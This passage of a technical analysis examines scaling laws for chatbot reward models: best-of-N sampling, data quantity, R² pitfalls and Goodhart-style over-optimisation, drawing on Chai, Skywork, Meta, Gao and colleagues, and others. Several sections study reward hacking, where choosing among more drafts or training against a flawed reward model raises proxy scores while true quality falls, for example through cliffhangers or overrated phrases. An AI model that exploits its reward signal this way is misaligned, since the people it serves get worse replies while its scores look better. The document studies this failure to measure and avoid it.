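where N is the number of parameters and C is the computing power used in training. R² is the share of the variation that the fitted curve accounts for, with 1 meaning a perfect fit. By these formulas, ten times more parameters reduce the loss by 9%, and ten times more compute reduces it by 8%. Neither formula contains the amount of data. The researchers assumed that the models had enough of it, so POLAR can't support a claim about data. The loss also measures how well the model tells chatbots apart, before it has seen any human ranking.

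With only five points, the high R² values are weak evidence for a power law or any other particular shape. The formula implies that loss falls by only 12% across the whole range of model sizes. If the power law were exactly true and the five sizes were evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, a log-linear formula would fit the same points with an R² of 0.9996, so the two formulas cannot be distinguished using these data.

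R² is also a poor alarm for a curve that is flattening. Suppose that four successive tenfold increases in data add 4, 3.5, 3 and 2.5 points:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain | 0 | 4 | 7.5 | 10.5 | 13 |

A straight line fits these five points with an R² of 0.992, even though the gain per step has already shrunk by more than a third and would reach zero after five more steps if it kept shrinking at that pace. The same problem occurs with real data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. For their smallest model, a logarithmic curve had an R² of 0.990, and a curve that grows more slowly, with the square root of the logarithm, had an R² of 0.992.

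### Twelve million pairs without a gain

The Chinese company Skywork AI offers the clearest evidence that the number of preference pairs can be the wrong measure of data for a scaling curve. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs from public sources. In an experiment on an early version of this collection, they started with a reward model trained on a small, carefully checked set drawn from about 80,000 pairs, then added 12 million uncurated pairs to the training data. The average benchmark score did not rise above the starting model's, even though the data had grown more than a hundredfold.

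The same pool did produce steady gains after the team curated it. Human annotators checked a small part, and language models extended their judgments to the rest. In the final training run, an 8B model trained on only 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the total, beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70B parameters.

Care in labelling made a measurable difference. Starting from an average score of 71.0, the researchers added data that annotators had labelled in three ways:

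| What the annotators had | Average score |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two replies | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and of what a good reply needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a strict protocol | 74.2 |

Letting language models filter the data without human guidance added only 0.1 points.

These results seem to conflict with a finding from Meta's character chatbots. In their three-annotator experiment, Nie and colleagues also trained a reward model on all the pairs, using one randomly chosen annotator's label for each. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, this model was 71.0% accurate, about the same as the model trained only on such pairs. Having more pairs to learn from may have made up for the noisier labels.

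The difference probably comes from whether the labeling errors are random or systematic. Random annotator errors cancel out as the data grow, but many labels in Skywork's raw pool were wrong in a consistent way. Swapping purely random labels would have taught the model nothing, yet when the team swapped the preferred and rejected replies in pairs it had discarded and added them to the training data, the 8B model's average rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

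Pseudo-labels contain both random and systematic error. Interruptions add random noise, which averages out in a larger data set. But when users write back because the bot ended on a cliffhanger, the model learns to score cliffhangers higher, and ten times more data will reinforce that bias.

Skywork's finished models also illustrate how much a curve can depend on the starting point. All eight trained on the same 26 million curated pairs, but they were built on two families of language models:

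| Base model | Parameters | Average score on seven benchmarks | Gain per doubling of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6B | 70.9 | – |
| Qwen3 | 1.7B | 75.2 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3 | 4B | 77.8 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3 | 8B | 79.3 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | 72.3 | – |
| Llama 3.2 | 3B | 77.1 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 85.8 | 6.1 |

Neither series is log-linear. Each doubling adds less than the one before with Qwen3, while the gains speed up with Llama, perhaps because its 8B model belongs to a different release. A company that had tested only Qwen3 would have drawn the opposite conclusion from one that had tested only Llama.

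### From accuracy to a better chatbot

For several years, developers compared reward models mainly on RewardBench, a public set of reply pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. Liu and colleagues tested 31 open reward models on it and on newer benchmarks. They found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 did not reliably improve scores on the newer benchmarks. Their smallest model scored 85.2 on RewardBench, and a much larger competing model, with 27 billion parameters, scored 95.0. Their averages over seven benchmarks were nearly equal, at 70.9 and 71.0.

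RewardBench 2, released in 2025, is harder than the original RewardBench, partly because the reward model must pick the best of several replies instead of the better of two. Its developers report that scores correlate closely with best-of-N results. They found that scores predict reinforcement learning results less reliably, where a reward model built on a different base model from the chatbot can do badly despite a high score.

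POLAR's offline accuracy did not reflect two improvements that appeared after reinforcement learning. Its versions with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters predicted human preferences about equally well. Dou and colleagues then used each to train four chatbots by reinforcement learning and tested the chatbots on 20 benchmarks. The larger reward model's advantage was 3.6 points with Llama-3.1-8B and 1.9 with Qwen2.5-32B, but only about 0.6 with the other two chatbots. Leaving out POLAR's first training stage also made little difference to preference accuracy, but it lowered the average result after reinforcement learning from 63.2 to 60.8 with the 7B version.

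An offline scaling curve can also be misleading. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied language models that read two stories and name the better one. They trained some of these judges to reason in writing before answering ("thinking" judges) and others to give only a verdict ("answer-only" judges). The gold standard was a larger judge with 32 billion parameters, which the researchers had trained on Reddit votes. Thinking judges agreed with it more often than answer-only judges did at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

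The researchers then used each judge to train a story-writing model, repeatedly comparing two of the model's new stories and pushing it towards the one the judge preferred. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the gold judge gave higher ratings to the model trained with the answer-only judge, even though that judge was less accurate.

The results for the 4B judges show how this happened over time. Training had raised the thinking judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%. The writer trained with it reached a rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460, a case of over-optimisation. A writer trained for equally long with the untrained thinking judge finished slightly higher, at 542. The writer trained with the answer-only judge peaked at 961. In another experiment, thinking judges taken from partway through their training sometimes produced better writers than the finished, more accurate judges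 did.

These results are less general than they sound. The gold judge is a model, and it agreed with the Reddit votes on only 79% of held-out pairs. A smaller check with a different AI judge was inconclusive. The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. Bigger judges did tend to produce better writers, even when the judge was already larger than the writer, so scale helped, although accuracy was an unreliable measure of its benefit.

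Most of the failures occurred when developers trained a chatbot against the reward model, and using one to select among drafts has a better record. Nakano and colleagues used a separate reward model, trained on different data, to predict how often people would prefer the best of N answers to a single answer. The predictions closely matched human choices up to N = 64, where people preferred the selected answer 68% of the time. The researchers did not trust the same model to judge chatbots that had been through reinforcement learning. Still, better offline scores can carry over to training. Alibaba's forum stage, which had improved most offline scores, also improved the chatbots in the company's training pipeline, raising an internal score for creative writing from 73.5 to 78.1.

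### When the test data change too

Meta's live test of training prompts suggested that recency can matter as well as quantity, and a growing collection of labels mixes the two. Nie and colleagues published a table that makes it possible to separate these effects. They trained four reward models, each on all the data collected up to a certain date in 2024, and tested every model on held-back pairs from each batch. These are the accuracies for annotators' judgments of logged conversations:

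| Training data up to | September pairs | October pairs | November pairs | December pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% | 65.2% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% | 67.2% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% | 72.0% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% | 74.6% |

The 9.4-point rise in accuracy in the last column looks like a healthy scaling curve, but on the September pairs, three further batches of data added only 1.7 points. The large gains came on the other pairs, each time when their own batch entered the training data. Accuracy on the October pairs rose by 15 points when the October data was added, and then by only about one more point.

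The overall scores are averages over the four batches, and weights of roughly 54%, 19%, 16% and 11% reproduce all of them to within 0.4 points. With those weights, the September pairs account for less than one point of the overall rise. About nine-tenths of the apparent scaling comes from the reward model adapting to newer data.

The effect on a fitted slope could be large. Meta does not give the sizes of the training batches, but if they were in the same proportions as the test batches, the training data slightly less than doubled between September and December. In that case, overall accuracy rose by about ten points per doubling, while accuracy on the September pairs alone rose by about two, which is close to the rate in WebGPT.

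Nie and colleagues interpret the table as a success because each new batch improved the model without making it forget the old ones. That is fair, and staying up to date is valuable for a product whose users and features keep changing. But it is a different benefit from log-linear improvement with more data. Each model scored between 72% and 74% on the newest batch it had trained on, so the new data mostly kept accuracy where it was. A company in that position has to keep collecting labels, and a rival with fewer but fresher labels might do just as well.

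The results weakly suggest that more data also helps with conversations the model has not seen. Accuracy on the next month's pairs, before the model trained on them, was 57.2%, 55.7% and 61.9%. Where annotators chatted with the characters themselves, it was 50.3%, 51.0% and 54.6%. Both series end higher than they began, but three points are too few to show a trend, and the December pairs may have resembled the November ones.

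Live tests do not remove this problem, because they all run on current users. If a company's smaller training sets contain only old conversations, its reward models will improve with more data partly because the larger sets are more recent. A company can avoid this by drawing every training set at random from the same pool, so that all the sets cover the same dates. Nakano and colleagues did something close to this by training on different fractions of one collection of comparisons, so their 1.8% per doubling is a better estimate of the effect of data quantity than the much steeper rise in Meta's last column.

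## What theory predicts about the shape of the gains

Many other curves would fit Chai's measurements as closely as its two straight lines do. Mathematical models of how replies and scoring errors vary can narrow the choice, because they imply how the gain must grow. In these models, the gain is log-linear only under particular conditions. More often it grows somewhat more slowly, reaches a ceiling or starts to fall.

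### The best of N draws

Suppose that the quality of a chatbot's drafts follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), and that the reward model ranks them perfectly. Measure quality in standard deviations above the average draft. The user then sees the largest of N independent draws. All N fall below a value x with probability Φ(x)^N, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw does. Differentiating gives the distribution of the largest draw, and its average is

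E_N = ∫ x · N φ(x) Φ(x)^(N − 1) dx,

where φ is the bell curve itself. This comes to 1.03 for N = 4, 1.42 for N = 8, 1.77 for N = 16 and 2.07 for N = 32. Successive doublings therefore add 0.39, 0.34 and 0.30.

A short argument limits how fast E_N can grow. For any positive t, e^(t × largest draw) is one of the N terms e^(t × draw), so it cannot exceed their sum, which averages N e^(t²/2). Because the exponential function curves upwards, e^(t × E_N) cannot exceed that average either. Taking logarithms gives

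E_N ≤ (ln N)/t + t/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln N), where it equals √(2 ln N). The gain thus grows like √(ln N), which is slower than ln N.

The bound grows at the right rate but is inaccurate for small N, giving 2.35 instead of 1.77 at N = 16, for example. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) includes the next term of the approximation, (ln ln N + ln 4π)/(2√(2 ln N)). This term subtracts 0.75 at N = 16 and still subtracts 0.60 at N = 1,024, so the exact averages are better for testing Chai's numbers.

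Other distributions of quality give other curves. The table shows the gain over an average draft, in standard deviations, for a perfect scorer:

| Drafts | Quality spread evenly over a fixed range | Normal quality | Exponential quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.08 |
| 8 | 1.35 | 1.42 | 1.72 |
| 16 | 1.53 | 1.77 | 2.38 |
| 32 | 1.63 | 2.07 | 3.06 |
| 1,024 | 1.73 | 3.25 | 6.51 |

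The three columns nearly agree at N = 4 but differ almost fourfold at N = 1,024. Only the exponential column becomes log-linear. Each of its entries is the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, which approaches ln N − 0.42. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the pattern with one parameter, θ. The largest of N draws grows like (ln N)^(1/θ), where θ is 2 for normal tails, 1 for exponential tails and less than 1 for heavier ones.

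Chai's sampling claim would therefore hold at large N if the quality of the drafts for a message had an exponential tail. Conversation lengths on its app have even heavier tails, but these reflect differences between users and conversations, while best-of-N depends on differences between drafts of the same reply. If a draft's quality is the chance that the user writes again, it cannot exceed 1, so the curve must eventually resemble the first column.

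### A scorer that makes mistakes

A real reward model's score is the reply's quality plus an error. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with variances a and b, the average quality of replies with a given score is a/(a + b) times that score, with both measured from their averages. When the variances are equal, half of any gain in score is a gain in quality. If both variances are 1, choosing the best of 16 replies raises the score by 2.50 on average but quality by 1.25, whereas a perfect scorer would raise quality by 1.77.

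In general, the gain in quality is ρ × E_N, where ρ is the correlation between score and quality. Errors of this kind lower the whole curve by a constant factor without changing its shape. More drafts always help, and better training data help by raising ρ.

Errors that depend on quality can do more damage. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that for very high scores the share becomes

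(a + c)/(a + b + 2c),

where c is the covariance between quality and error. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so every extra point of score costs a quarter of a point of quality. A reward model that most overrates the worst replies could behave like this. Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude the case by assuming that quality varies more than the error does, which nobody has checked for a companion chatbot.

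### Chai's sampling curve against rival shapes

To compare these shapes with Chai's test, assume that conversation length rises in proportion to the quality of the chosen reply. Going from 4 drafts to 8 added 6.90% in the current version of the paper. Scaling each curve to match that step gives these predictions for the gain over 4 drafts:

| Shape | 16 drafts | 1,024 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Quality spread evenly over a fixed range | +11.0% | +15% |
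| Normal quality | +12.9% | +39% |
| Log-linear gain | +13.8% | +55% |
| Exponential quality | +14.1% | +59% |

Irvine and colleagues observed a gain of 13.62% with 16 drafts, which fits the normal and log-linear curves equally well. Even the prediction in the top row, where sampling has almost reached its ceiling, is only about 1.4 standard errors below the observed gain. At 1,024 drafts, the predicted gains range from 15% to 59%, before any loss from delay or over-optimisation.

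Given a total gain of about 13.4 points from 4 to 16 drafts, the normal curve predicts that the first doubling adds about one point more than the second. The standard error of that difference is 2.3 points, so Chai would need about 45 times as many sessions to detect it reliably.

Including the control group, which gets one draft per message, would help much more. Given the same 13.4-point gain, the normal curve predicts that going from 1 draft to 4 adds about 19 points, and the straight line predicts about 13. That is a gap of more than 5 points, with the same standard error. Chai's other tests with 4 drafts can't replace this comparison because their lifts vary too much. For the combined label, two short tests found lifts of 28% and 37%, which favours a curve that bends at least as much as the normal one, but the 30-day test found 16.8%, about midway between the two predictions.

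Slingshot AI's simulated conversations fit the normal curve better than the straight line. When both are scaled to match the gain from the first doubling of drafts, the normal curve predicts a 4.2-point rise in retention at 64 drafts, and the straight line predicts 6.0 points. The rise in the simulation was 3.74 points.

The shape also affects Chai's estimate of how many drafts are worth generating. Chai's trend line extended to about 88 drafts. Doubling that number would add 6.7 points if the line were straight but about 4.4 on the normal curve, so the longer wait for replies would cancel the benefit at a smaller number of drafts.

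### What heavy-tailed errors do

A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that heavy-tailed scoring errors can make selection useless. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of replies above a score threshold returns to the average for unselected replies as the threshold rises, even though the scores keep improving.

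An example with two kinds of draft shows why. Half are good, with quality 1, and half are bad, with quality 0. If a draft scores 10, it is either a good draft with an error of 9 or a bad draft with an error of 10. The chance that it is good depends on how much rarer the larger error is:

| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student's t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
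| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 73% | 55% |

The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1, the Laplace errors have exponential tails and a scale of 1, and the Student's t errors have heavy tails and 3 degrees of freedom. Drawing more replies raises the winning score, so each column shows how best-of-N changes as N grows. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result for quality that has an upper limit and errors independent of quality. With normal errors, the chosen replies approach the best possible quality. With Laplace errors, they level off below it, and with heavy-tailed errors, they fall back to the average.

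In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong version in which heavy-tailed errors tend to be largest for the worst replies. Selecting for very high scores then pushes expected quality towards its minimum.

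Best-of-N is less exposed than reinforcement learning to rare replies that the reward model wildly overrates. Suppose one reply in a billion contains a phrase that the reward model overrates in this way. Reinforcement learning could make the chatbot use it in 1% of replies at a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats, because the divergence averages over all replies. Choosing the best of 16 replies has a higher divergence, up to 1.84 nats, but makes any particular reply at most 16 times more common. Zhang and colleagues accordingly find that best-of-N avoids the severe form of the problem, in which the score grows without limit at almost no KL divergence. The quality of its replies can still fall back to average.

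Limiting the range of the scores does not protect best-of-N, although Kwa and colleagues list it as a protection during training. Gui and colleagues point out that best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores, so converting them to probabilities between 0 and 1, as Chai's classifier does, never changes which response best-of-N picks.

Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 replies from a Llama chatbot with Starling 7B, an open reward model, and found a roughly normal distribution. This is mildly reassuring because light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, although scores are not a direct measure of error. But Gao and colleagues had already seen over-optimisation in their simulations, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality.

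Yano and colleagues show how little dependence it takes. They study questions with right and wrong answers, and let the scores of each group follow a normal distribution. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, sampling helps at first and then hurts. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

N = exp[(μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²)],

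where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations of the scores. Take a gap of 1 between the means and a standard deviation of 1 for right answers. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.4, the crossover comes at about 23 drafts. If it is 1.25, it comes at about 3,000. A reward model that is merely less certain about strange replies could fit this description.

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a compatible result in a solvable regression model, where more samples steadily reduce the error only if the scorer's weights are close enough to the true weights.

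Tests with few drafts reveal almost nothing about such failures. Gui and colleagues prove that if a reward model goes wrong only in the top 0.1% of its scores, this can change the average result by at most 1.6% of the range of quality at N = 16, and by at most 64% at N = 1,024. In their simulations, errors from t distributions with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom produced a peak and a decline within 512 drafts at every correlation they tried. With 30 degrees of freedom, the curve was still rising at 512, although the theorem implies that it must eventually fall. Chai's trend line extrapolated a rising curve beyond the number of drafts tested, which Gui and colleagues advise against ever doing.

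### A limit on what comparisons can teach

For data, the most direct theory comes from Aouad and colleagues, who ask how much better a chatbot's replies can become when developers have M pairwise comparisons and allow a KL divergence of K nats. In their model, every possible reply has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. Each reply is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. They prove that the average gain over the original chatbot cannot exceed

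σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The dependence on K follows from a standard inequality. Moving to a distribution with a KL divergence of K nats from the original raises the average of any quantity f by at most K + ln E[e^f] − E[f], where both expectations are over the original distribution. If f is t times the reward above its mean, with t > 0, and rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, this limit is K + t²σ²/2. Dividing by t limits the gain in reward to K/t + tσ²/2, which is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Best-of-N has a divergence of about ln N for large N, so the limit is about σ√(2 ln N), which matches the earlier √(2 ln N) law. The square-root form also matches the rise that Gao and colleagues measured before their gold reward began to fall.

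For the data part, M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies, and the developers know nothing about the rest. On average, no more than 2pM of the compared replies suit a new prompt. At best, the developers can pick the best of these or fall back on a reply of average expected quality. The fallback accounts for the 1 in the formula. The argument that limited the largest of N draws now applies with 1 + 2pM in place of N.

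Both limits apply at once, so the smaller one decides. If K is large enough not to matter and p is 1%, the limit develops like this:

| Comparisons | Limit on the gain, in units of σ | Added by the last tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.47 | – |
| 10,000 | 3.26 | 0.79 |
| 100,000 | 3.90 | 0.64 |
| 1 million | 4.45 | 0.55 |

Aouad and colleagues construct a method that comes close to the upper limit. It compares every pair within a set of about √(2M) replies, which reveals the set's full ranking and lets the chatbot choose the best suitable reply from it. When M and K are large, the gain is within a factor of √2 of the limit. Noisy labels do not change the growth rate, because each reply takes part in many comparisons and its share of wins stabilizes.

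The theory's weak point is its assumption that rewards are independent. It treats the reward of any reply outside the comparisons as completely unknown, whereas a real reward model generalises. It can learn from a million chats that questions keep people talking, and then score a question it has never seen. The parameter p loosely represents how far data from one prompt carry over to another, but no one can look up its value for Chai's app. The formula is better taken as a suggested shape for the gains than as a limit on a particular product, and it needs support from experiments.

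### Testing the square-root law

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They took 1,000 prompts from Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, and had a small Qwen chatbot write 600 replies to each. The gold model judged each prompt's replies in 300 separate pairs. They then trained proxy reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on increasingly large subsets of these comparisons, from 600 to all 300,000.

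For the test they generated 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts. They let each proxy choose the best of N for many values of N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward it reached. They also tried exponential tilting, which favours high-scoring replies without always taking the top one and approximates ideal reinforcement learning. In some runs they made the labels noisy, which reversed about a third of them. They then fitted each formula to ten amounts of data. These are some of the results:

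| Proxy | Labels | Selection | R² with √ln M | R² with ln M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 |
| 4B | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 |

For the smallest proxy, the two formulas fit almost equally well, with the log-linear one slightly better when labels are noisy. With exact labels, the square-root law fits the two larger proxies better by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.002 in the last row). Real preference labels are noisy, so the cases most like a commercial data set are the least decisive.

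The experiment covers a wide range of M, but the numbers of prompts and training steps rose with M. The researchers added comparisons by increasing the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000. Each training step used 600 comparisons, so the smallest data set allowed one step and the largest 500. Part of the curve may therefore reflect how quickly a reward model learns its task.

No people judged the replies, and Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work. On the four prompts they examined, the gold scores were not quite normally distributed, with a longer tail of bad replies than of good ones.

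### Chai's data curve against rival shapes

The two formulas are hard to tell apart because the square root of a logarithm is nearly straight when plotted against the logarithm. Make both curves agree at the smallest and largest amounts of data, and let A and B be the natural logarithms of those amounts. As a share of the total gain, the widest gap between the curves is

(√B − √A) / (4(√B + √A)).

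The largest gap between the log-linear curve and the square-root law is 4.2% of the total gain for 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and 2.7% for Chai's 62,000 to 24 million rows. Chai's fitted gain over that range is 29.6 points, so the curves differ by at most 0.8 points. The reported errors on single lifts are about 1.4 points, so Chai's data cannot distinguish log-linear growth from the square-root law.

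The choice between these two hardly matters for forecasting. Whether the gains have a ceiling matters much more, and the theory gives a reason to expect one. Aouad and colleagues let N rise to whatever value worked best for each amount of data, but Chai kept it at 4. If quality is normally distributed, even a perfect scorer can gain only 1.03 standard deviations with N fixed at 4. More data can bring the correlation ρ closer to its maximum, but it can't raise the gain above that limit.

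Suppose, as in ordinary averaging, that the part of the error variance due to limited data shrinks in proportion to 1/M. The lift then follows

lift = C / √(1 + M₀/M),

where C is the ceiling and M₀ sets how quickly the curve approaches it. Choosing C = 36.9 and M₀ = 4.06 million makes this curve meet Chai's line at 62,000 and 24 million rows. The table leaves out the 14-point jump that came with the change of settings:

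| Rows | Log-linear | Square-root law | Curve with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62,000 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 250,000 | 11.5% | 12.1% | 8.9% |
| 1 million | 18.3% | 19.1% | 16.4% |
| 4 million | 25.2% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| 24 million | 34.1% | 34.1% | 34.1% |
| 1 billion | 52.7% | 50.0% | 36.8% |

Between the end points, the curve with a ceiling stays within 2.7 points of the straight line, about two of the reported standard errors. From 6 to 48 million rows, its average slope is 7.7 points per tenfold increase in rows, compared with 11.4 for the straight line, a difference that would have been barely detectable in Chai's last test. But the curve is almost flat after 24 million rows, while the straight line rises another 18.5 points by a billion.

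As with the offline curves, a high R² would not rule out a ceiling, because a straight line fitted to seven evenly spaced, noise-free points on the curve with a ceiling has an R² of 0.988. R² can still be used to reject shapes that are badly wrong. For Aouad and colleagues' smallest proxy with exact labels, R² was only 0.571 for growth in proportion to M and 0.803 for growth with √M, so returns clearly diminished.

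More data points within the old range would do little to distinguish the curves. At 240 million rows, ten times Chai's upper figure, the straight line predicts a lift of 45.6% and the curve with a ceiling predicts 36.6%. That 9-point gap is more than six times the usual error, so a single well-run test could show whether a ceiling is near. The square-root law predicts 44.1%, and would still be almost as hard to distinguish from the straight line as before.

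## Controlled experiments on choosing from too many samples

Chai tested no more than 16 drafts, and in theory the curve could rise, level off or fall beyond that. Extending it to thousands of drafts with human judges would be expensive, because the effects are small and each point on the curve needs many judgments. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using one large reward model in place of human judges and training smaller reward models on its labels.

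### A reward model in the role of the human

The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A chatbot with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of replies to the same prompt, and the researchers always labeled the reply with the higher gold score as the winner. They created 100,000 comparisons this way, set aside a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The training data included which reply won, but not the gold scores.

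The chatbot then wrote many replies to each prompt. The researchers picked the one with the highest proxy score and looked up its gold score. They set the scale so that the chatbot's average reply scored 0 and gold scores had a variance of 1.

One of their samples uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and a proxy with 12 million parameters:

| Drafts | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
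|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score can only rise as the pool grows, but the gold score fluctuates. The pattern becomes smooth only when the researchers average over many prompts.

### The law and its peak

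The average gold reward under best-of-N followed the formula

R = d(α − βd), with d = √KL.

Here α is the rate of gain at the start, and β sets how fast the gain erodes. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to replies unlike those in the proxy's training data. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which is zero at

d = α/(2β).

This peak has a height of α²/(4β). Beyond it, extra drafts lower the average quality. At twice the peak's d, or four times its KL divergence, the chosen replies are no better than random ones.

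This formula passed the advance test at up to 60,000 drafts. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which kept climbing while the gold reward fell. A company that watches only its reward model would therefore see scores rise both before and after the gold reward peaked.

The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a chatbot with 6 billion parameters as for the smaller one. The larger chatbot gained less from selection because its replies were better to begin with. This comparison covers only two chatbots.

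### How far the industry tests reach

The standard KL formula makes it possible to place other tests on the same axis:

| Test | Most drafts | KL divergence (nats) | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai's live test | 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| WebGPT, with human judges | 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 |
| Slingshot AI, with simulated users | 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 |
| End of Chai's trend line | 88 | 3.49 | 1.87 |
| Gao and colleagues, choosing the formula | 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
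| Gao and colleagues, testing the formula | 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 |

Chai's sampling test started at 4 drafts, or 0.64 nats, so it covers 1.2 nats, about an eighth of the range in the controlled study.

If conversation length follows the same law, two measurements would be enough to calculate α and β, and therefore the peak. The first is the gain from one draft to 4, which Chai's other tests suggest is 28%, 37% or about 50%. The second is the further gain of 13.62% from 4 drafts to 16.

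Take the lift of 37%. With 16 drafts, the lift over a single draft is then 1.37 × 1.1362 − 1, or 55.7%. Dividing each lift by its d gives α − 0.80β = 0.464 and α − 1.35β = 0.411. The solution is α = 0.54 and β = 0.095, which puts the peak at d = 2.84. The three lifts give very different answers:

| Lift with 4 drafts | α | β | Drafts at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 0.37 | 0.03 | More than 10^19 |
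| 37% | 0.54 | 0.10 | About 8,500 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.19 | About 170 |

Chai's published numbers are therefore compatible with either a peak at twice the end of its trend line or no reachable peak. Sampling errors would widen this range.

### What a straight line would have predicted

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, by Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), contains a constructed example with an exact formula, which makes it easy to test a straight-line forecast. The proxy score x is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The gold reward is proportional to x¹²(1 − x), scaled so that its maximum is 1. Up to a proxy score of 0.92, a higher proxy score means a better reply. Above that, quality drops steeply to zero. The average gold reward for the best of N is

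N / (0.0294 × (N + 12)(N + 13)).

The last column of this table is a log-linear fit to the first four rows:

| Drafts | Gold reward | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 32 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| 64 | 0.37 | 1.11 |

The fit to the first four points has an R² of 0.998. At 64 drafts, the line predicts an average reward that is three times the true value and above the highest possible reward. Chai's curve can't bend this early, since it gained about as much from 8 drafts to 16 as from 4 to 8. But a company that stopped at 8 drafts in this example would have evidence for a log-linear law that looks better than Chai's.

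Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that the average gold reward can change direction at most once as N grows. That is true of single-peaked rewards like this one, but not of every reward. Suppose that the good replies are those with proxy scores between the 60th and 80th percentiles or in the top 1%. The chance of choosing a good reply is then

0.8^N − 0.6^N + 1 − 0.99^N.

The figure rises to 33% at N = 3, falls to 17% at N = 14 and climbs to 63% at N = 100, so a company that has found one turning point may have missed others.

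### More data helped, without a clean law

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. Larger proxies did not need noticeably less data to pass this threshold, although the researchers note that other internal results at OpenAI disagreed. Above the threshold, more data raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation. But α and β changed less regularly with the amount of data than with the size of the proxy, so the researchers offer no formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues tried to fill that gap in September 2026 by proposing a square-root law.

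New comparisons reduced the loss far more than extra training on old ones. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons brought the average loss to 0.686, and four passes brought it to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons, which takes the same number of training steps as the four passes, brought it to 0.655. This is some evidence that in other data curves, where training steps increased along with the data, the improvement came more from the data than from the extra steps.

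The controlled study provides little direct evidence about Chai's data curve. It ended at 90,000 comparisons, while Chai's curve runs from 62,000 rows to 48 million. Each of the study's noise-free comparisons of two replies to the same prompt also carries much more information than one of Chai's rows, which records whether a user wrote again.

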